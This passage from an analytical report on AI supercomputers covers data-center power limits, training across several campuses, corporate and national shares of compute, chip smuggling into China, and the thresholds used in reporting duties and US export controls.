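Pilz and colleagues expected power to become the main constraint. A company can order chips from an existing production line and borrow money in many places, but a campus needs all its electricity at one location. In early 2025, no publicly reported campus exceeded 1 GW. They thought 2 GW in 2028 was likely feasible, but that 9 GW in 2030 would face severe problems with permits and equipment, and possibly opposition from residents. Sevilla and colleagues had projected a lower figure, 6 GW. The 99 data centers that Epoch AI tracked in late 2026 had a combined 20.4 GW.

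The power forecast for 2028 looks sound. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin as the largest planned site, with 2.26 GW of computing equipment in the second quarter of 2028, or about 2.7 GW with cooling. The study's method gives 2.6 GW for June 2028 when the missing three months are added back.

Epoch AI found that the three record sites planned for 2028 had only about half the power expected from its own faster trend. A line through the planned sites shows power rising 1.5× a year. Combined with the study's 1.34× improvement in energy efficiency, this would double the performance of the largest campus every year instead of every nine months. But five planned sites are weak evidence of a slowdown, as the researchers point out, and construction plans are less complete for later years.

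Builders have so far avoided some grid-connection delays by generating their own power. For Colossus 2, xAI installed gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster. In April 2026 the civil rights organization NAACP and two environmental law groups sued, alleging that the company was running turbines without permits. According to the data firm Cleanview, the state regulator counted 46 turbines, and satellite images from mid-May showed 59. When the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut the turbines down, xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. A ruling against the turbines could therefore stop the data centers too.

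Other developers are taking the same route. Vantage plans to run a 2 GW Stargate campus in Shackelford County, Texas, on its own gas plant. The largest proposals worldwide still rely on fully off-grid power, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026). Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals above 100 MW in the first half of the year and found growing problems with power, supply chains, local opposition and legislation. These problems had not yet reduced the number of proposals, but many may never be built, so the count mainly reflects what developers want.

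### Training across several campuses

If one campus can't get enough power, a company can train a model across several. Each site holds part of the chips, and the sites exchange updates over long-distance links. Pilz and colleagues expected power shortages to make this kind of decentralized training more common. Google DeepMind reportedly trained Gemini 1.0 this way, as did OpenAI with GPT-4.5. But Epoch AI says linked campuses are uncommon and that companies have demonstrated them only below the scale of the largest systems.

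Companies are already spreading their capacity across multiple sites, whether or not they link them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW and moved the capacity elsewhere. Anthropic's five financed data centers range from 168 to 430 MW, and using several developers lets it build them in parallel. Such sites could each run finished models independently, so having several of them doesn't by itself show that anyone will train a model across them.

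Because the trend measures single campuses, it can miss computing capacity spread across linked sites. If a company builds three linked 3 GW sites in 2030 instead of one 9 GW site, its largest campus would fall two-thirds short of the projection, although the company could have the same number of chips available for training. The trend would appear to slow only because companies had changed how they build. Measuring single campuses can also overstate the capacity used to train one model today, because the owner of a giant data center may divide it among many users. Pilz and colleagues suggest that a company's total computing capacity may become the better measure.

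### What this means for forecasts of AI progress

Some forecasts depend on these construction dates. In November 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents if training runs kept growing at their usual rate. In its June 2026 list, the first single site due to reach that size was Cedar Rapids, in mid-November 2027. If Cedar Rapids is late, a run that large will have to wait or use several campuses.

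The projection also assumes that training runs will keep getting longer. If they stopped getting longer while company systems kept growing at their past rate, training compute would grow 3.0× a year instead of 4.2×. After five years, the largest run would use less than a fifth of the compute that the old trend predicts, and reaching the predicted level would take another year and a half. To stay on the old trend, company systems would have to double in performance about every six months.

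Slower growth in training compute does not necessarily slow AI progress by the same amount, because developers also improve their methods. Scaling laws predict a model's performance from the resources used to train it, for a given training method. A better method can produce better results from the same chips, and a forecast based only on hardware growth would miss those gains.

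## Who owns the machines, and what follows for compute governance

In 2019, governments and universities owned about 60% of the AI supercomputer performance in the study's dataset, and companies owned less than 40%. By March 2025, companies owned about 80% and the public sector about 15%. Pilz and colleagues classed the rest as mixed, either because both sectors owned the machine or because a government provided more than a quarter of a company project's funding. These shares are based on 16-bit performance. At each machine's fastest precision, companies held about 85%.

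The performance of leading company systems grew 2.7× a year (90% interval: 2.5× to 2.9×), doubling in a little over eight months. The performance of leading public systems grew 1.9× a year (1.6× to 2.2×), doubling in 13 months. If both sectors had grown at the same rate, a gap at least this wide would arise by chance about one time in 45 (p = 0.022). The largest known public machine in March 2025, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22% of Colossus's performance. If both growth rates held until 2030, the leading public machine would have about 4% of the leading company machine's performance.

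The main reason is money. El Capitan cost about $600 million and Colossus an estimated $7 billion, so El Capitan delivers 22% of Colossus's performance for roughly 9% of the price. Governments also build only a few machines, mostly for research, while a large technology company may build dozens to train models and run them for millions of users. Pilz and colleagues describe a loop in which products such as GPT-3 attracted investment, which paid for bigger machines, which were then used to make better products.

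By the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. That estimate isn't a direct update of the 80%, because it covers AI chips in systems of every size and counts only five companies. Other companies own AI chips too, so by this estimate the share owned by all companies is at least 71%.

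### Which countries have the capacity

The United States hosted about 75% of the performance in the dataset in March 2025, and China about 15%. American machines totaled 9.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 16 bits, almost five times China's 1.9 × 10²⁰. Machines in the European Union totaled 5.6 × 10¹⁹. In H100-equivalents, the American lead over China was nearly eightfold, 850,000 to 110,000, because that conversion uses each system's fastest precision, and most of the Chinese capacity apparently has no faster 8-bit mode. The paper gives the lead as "almost 9 times", which is more than its totals support. China's recorded share had reached about 40% in early 2022, but the team couldn't tell whether that peak was real or came from gaps in the data.

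Newer figures come from customs records, which Epoch AI can use to track chips because manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share of new capacity rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips, so its average chip is about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere.

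Web searches and customs records miss different things, so their agreement makes the ranking of the two countries fairly reliable. China's exact share is less certain, partly because of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI computing capacity.

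Pilz and colleagues expected the American lead to last at least another six years, because the United States dominates chip design and controls several inputs to chip production. The 2026 evidence fits that forecast so far. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as NVIDIA in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

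### Owner, host and user

These country shares depend on where the chips are. The owner or the user may be based somewhere else, and at many of the largest sites the owner and the user are different companies. The examples below come from Epoch AI's June 2026 list:

| Site | Host country | Owner | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | United States | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Anthropic |
| New Carlisle | United States | Amazon | Anthropic |
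| Stargate Abilene | United States | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Stargate UAE | United Arab Emirates | G42, an Emirati company | OpenAI |
| DayOne Nusajaya | Malaysia | none listed | none listed |

The Malaysian site had about 280,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, more than Colossus had when the study ended.

Regulators may need to know a supercomputer's location, owner or user, depending on their purpose. Grid planners and inspectors need the location, because a site draws its power and falls under the law where it stands. Competition authorities need to know the owner, as do governments that want the owner to screen customers or cut off dangerous ones. For rules about developing AI models, the user and its total computing capacity across all sites matter most.

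Single-site figures can badly understate how much compute a company uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. That was 3.7 times the capacity of New Carlisle, the largest site at the time. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so a register of owners would list little under either company's name.

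A register of owners would also include much computing capacity that has little to do with the most advanced models. Epoch AI's median estimates of the five leading developers' capacity add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, roughly 30% of all those sold through 2025.

### The case for reporting duties

Pilz and colleagues argue that private ownership means academic researchers get less access to large machines and governments learn less about AI development. On access, they cite Besiroglu and colleagues, who found that universities' share of large-scale machine learning models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023.

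Pilz and colleagues accept that researchers can rent chips from cloud companies for small jobs instead of owning a machine. They say that renting more than a few thousand chips, even briefly, can cost more than academics can afford. Buying the 2,000 H100s needed to enter the study's dataset in March 2025 would have cost $70 million at Colossus's hardware cost of $35,000 per chip. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that rising chip costs could price researchers out and urges Congress to increase funding for the National AI Research Resource, a public program that gives them computing access. More chips would help academics train models and run large experiments, but independent testing of a company's model depends more on the company granting access to it.

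The team suggests that governments could get better information by requiring companies to report the performance of their largest AI supercomputers and their total infrastructure across all campuses. Concentrated ownership makes this requirement easier to administer, despite the team's worry about private control, because reports from five American companies would cover about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity.

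Companies may resist reporting because they want to keep details of their systems from competitors. But a company can report to a regulator without publishing anything, and satellite images already show the size of the biggest sites. OpenAI has also disclosed its total computing capacity, measured in power, which grew from about 0.2 GW in late 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW by the close of 2025. Information about customers is more sensitive, but it is also what regulators would find hardest to get without company reports.

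Decentralized training is a harder problem. If a duty applies only to single sites above a certain size, a developer can avoid it by linking several smaller sites. Counting each owner's sites together solves this when one company owns them all, but not when a developer rents from several owners. Anthropic, for example, uses sites that belong to Amazon, SpaceXAI and the cloud company Fluidstack. A regulator would have to combine those owners' customer records or ask Anthropic.

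### Counting another country's machines

A domestic reporting requirement can't show how much computing capacity other countries have. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments could gather intelligence on this, both to judge their own position and to make future international agreements on AI easier to verify.

Chinese owners have good reason to hide their machines. In the late 2010s and early 2020s, announcements of Chinese supercomputers often led to American sanctions. The United States put the manufacturer Sugon, the chip designer Phytium and several national supercomputing centers on its trade blacklist. Owners of smuggled chips have even more to lose from publicity.

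Pilz and colleagues reply that greater secrecy has had little effect on their coverage. They added fewer Chinese systems for 2021 and 2022, but the number rose again in 2024, and the comparison with IDC's totals shows no lasting fall in coverage. But if IDC also misses smuggled chips, the comparison wouldn't show the gap. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

Trade records can help show where chips go without cooperation from their owners. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz finds that this mismatch is consistent with smuggling. The research firm SemiAnalysis separately estimates that restricted NVIDIA chips drawing more than 1.5 GW have reached China, according to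 AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At Colossus's 1.5 kW per chip, that would be about a million H100s, well within Epoch AI's range for smuggled capacity.

Such estimates are good enough to tell which country is ahead, but too rough to check compliance with a numerical limit on a country's capacity. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, nearly the capacity of Colossus 2 in November 2026. An agreement with such a limit would need declarations and inspections, with intelligence to check them.

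### A fixed threshold on a rising trend

A reporting duty needs a rule for which machines it covers. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required reports on computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. The order did not specify a precision. At 8 bits, the threshold works out as follows:

*10²⁰ ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵ per H100) = about 50,000 H100s*

At 16-bit precision, the figure is about 100,000. The order also reached beyond owners by allowing the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers collect verifications from their foreign resellers (Federal Register, 2023). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

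When Biden signed the order, the largest machine on the study's list was Frontier, with about a seventh of the threshold performance. By August 2024, Google's Papillion site was above the 8-bit threshold. Epoch AI's list shows six sites above that level when Trump revoked the order and more than 30 by the end of May 2026, although some might fall below it if each building were counted separately. In November 2026, Colossus 2 had 29 times the threshold performance.

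The study's trend predicts this kind of erosion. Suppose a regulator sets a threshold at the level of the leading machine. The time until it falls to a tenth of the leader is:

*ln 10 ÷ ln 2.54 = 2.303 ÷ 0.932 = 2.5 years*

It falls to a hundredth in twice that time. The growth of the record is arguably the better measure here, since the comparison is with the single largest machine:

| Growth of the leading machine | Threshold falls to a tenth | Threshold falls to a hundredth |
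|---|---|---|
| 1.9× a year (record, 2019 to March 2025) | 3.6 years | 7.2 years |
| 2.54× a year (the study's trend) | 2.5 years | 4.9 years |
| 3.3× a year (record since August 2024) | 1.9 years | 3.9 years |

A regulator could keep the reporting duty focused on the few largest projects by raising the threshold as machines grow. The study's own entry rule, 1% of the leading system's performance, works this way. Fixing the increases in advance would be risky, though. If a law set the threshold at the largest machine's performance and raised it 2.54× a year, but the record grew only 1.9× a year, after five years the threshold would be about four times the largest machine's performance and nobody would have to report. Tying the threshold to the largest reported machine would avoid this.

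The argument for leaving the threshold alone is that a model's danger may depend on what it can do, regardless of whether larger models exist. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A larger machine elsewhere does not make such a model any safer. This argument may even favor lowering the threshold, because training methods keep improving. But a $1,000 attack uses too little compute to reach any cluster threshold, so a cluster rule has to apply earlier, when a developer trains the model.

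A fixed threshold also reaches more owners as hardware gets cheaper. At Colossus's prices, a machine with 50,000 H100s costs about $1.8 billion. If performance per dollar keeps improving 1.36× a year, the same performance will cost about $380 million after five years. A short report is a small burden even on a $380 million project, which is a good reason to keep the threshold for reporting low and fixed. Inspections and licenses cost much more, so a threshold that rises with the largest machines suits them better.

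### What American export rules measure in 2026

The United States has tried limiting exports by the number of chips. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let buyers in most countries outside a group of close allies import up to 1,700 H100s without a license, and verified buyers up to 320,000, according to 3DTested's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. The larger allowance was more than Colossus contained at the time, but would be about a fifth of Colossus 2 in November 2026. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the rule.

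A draft from March 2026, since withdrawn, also set its requirements by scale. Buyers would have needed prior approval above 1,000 chips, according to an analysis from Fudan University. 3DTested's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that operators of medium-sized installations would have had to disclose how they used the installations and accept on-site inspections by American officials. The buyer's government would probably have had to negotiate directly with Washington for 200,000 or more of NVIDIA's GB300 chips. The draft counted all the chips one organization deployed in a country, so splitting them between campuses would not have avoided the limit. But its thresholds too would soon have been outdated. If a GB300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, the top tier began at 500,000 H100-equivalents, which was close to the capacity of the world's largest single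 site in early March 2026 and a third of the largest site's capacity by November.

The rule for China that took effect in January 2026 sets limits per chip. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that officials now judge license applications case by case for chips below certain performance thresholds, where they previously presumed denial. Chip speed in leading systems has grown 1.6× a year. At that rate, a threshold set at the speed of the best chips would fall to a tenth of the leading speed in about five years, twice as long as a threshold for whole machines would take. But a per-chip threshold doesn't by itself limit how many chips a buyer can combine, and larger numbers of chips account for half the performance growth in the study.

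In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export office (BIS) added a rule that depends largely on who uses the chips. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around export limits by using chips remotely in third countries. Under its main test, as described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips need a license if they go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

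Under the same rule, license requirements depend on both location and nationality. Exporters need licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because sellers there might divert them. Qualifying recipients with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt, but the exporter must report the shipments. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a license or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI. To comply, they will have to trace their large customers to their ultimate parent companies, which they can't do with satellite images and customs records.
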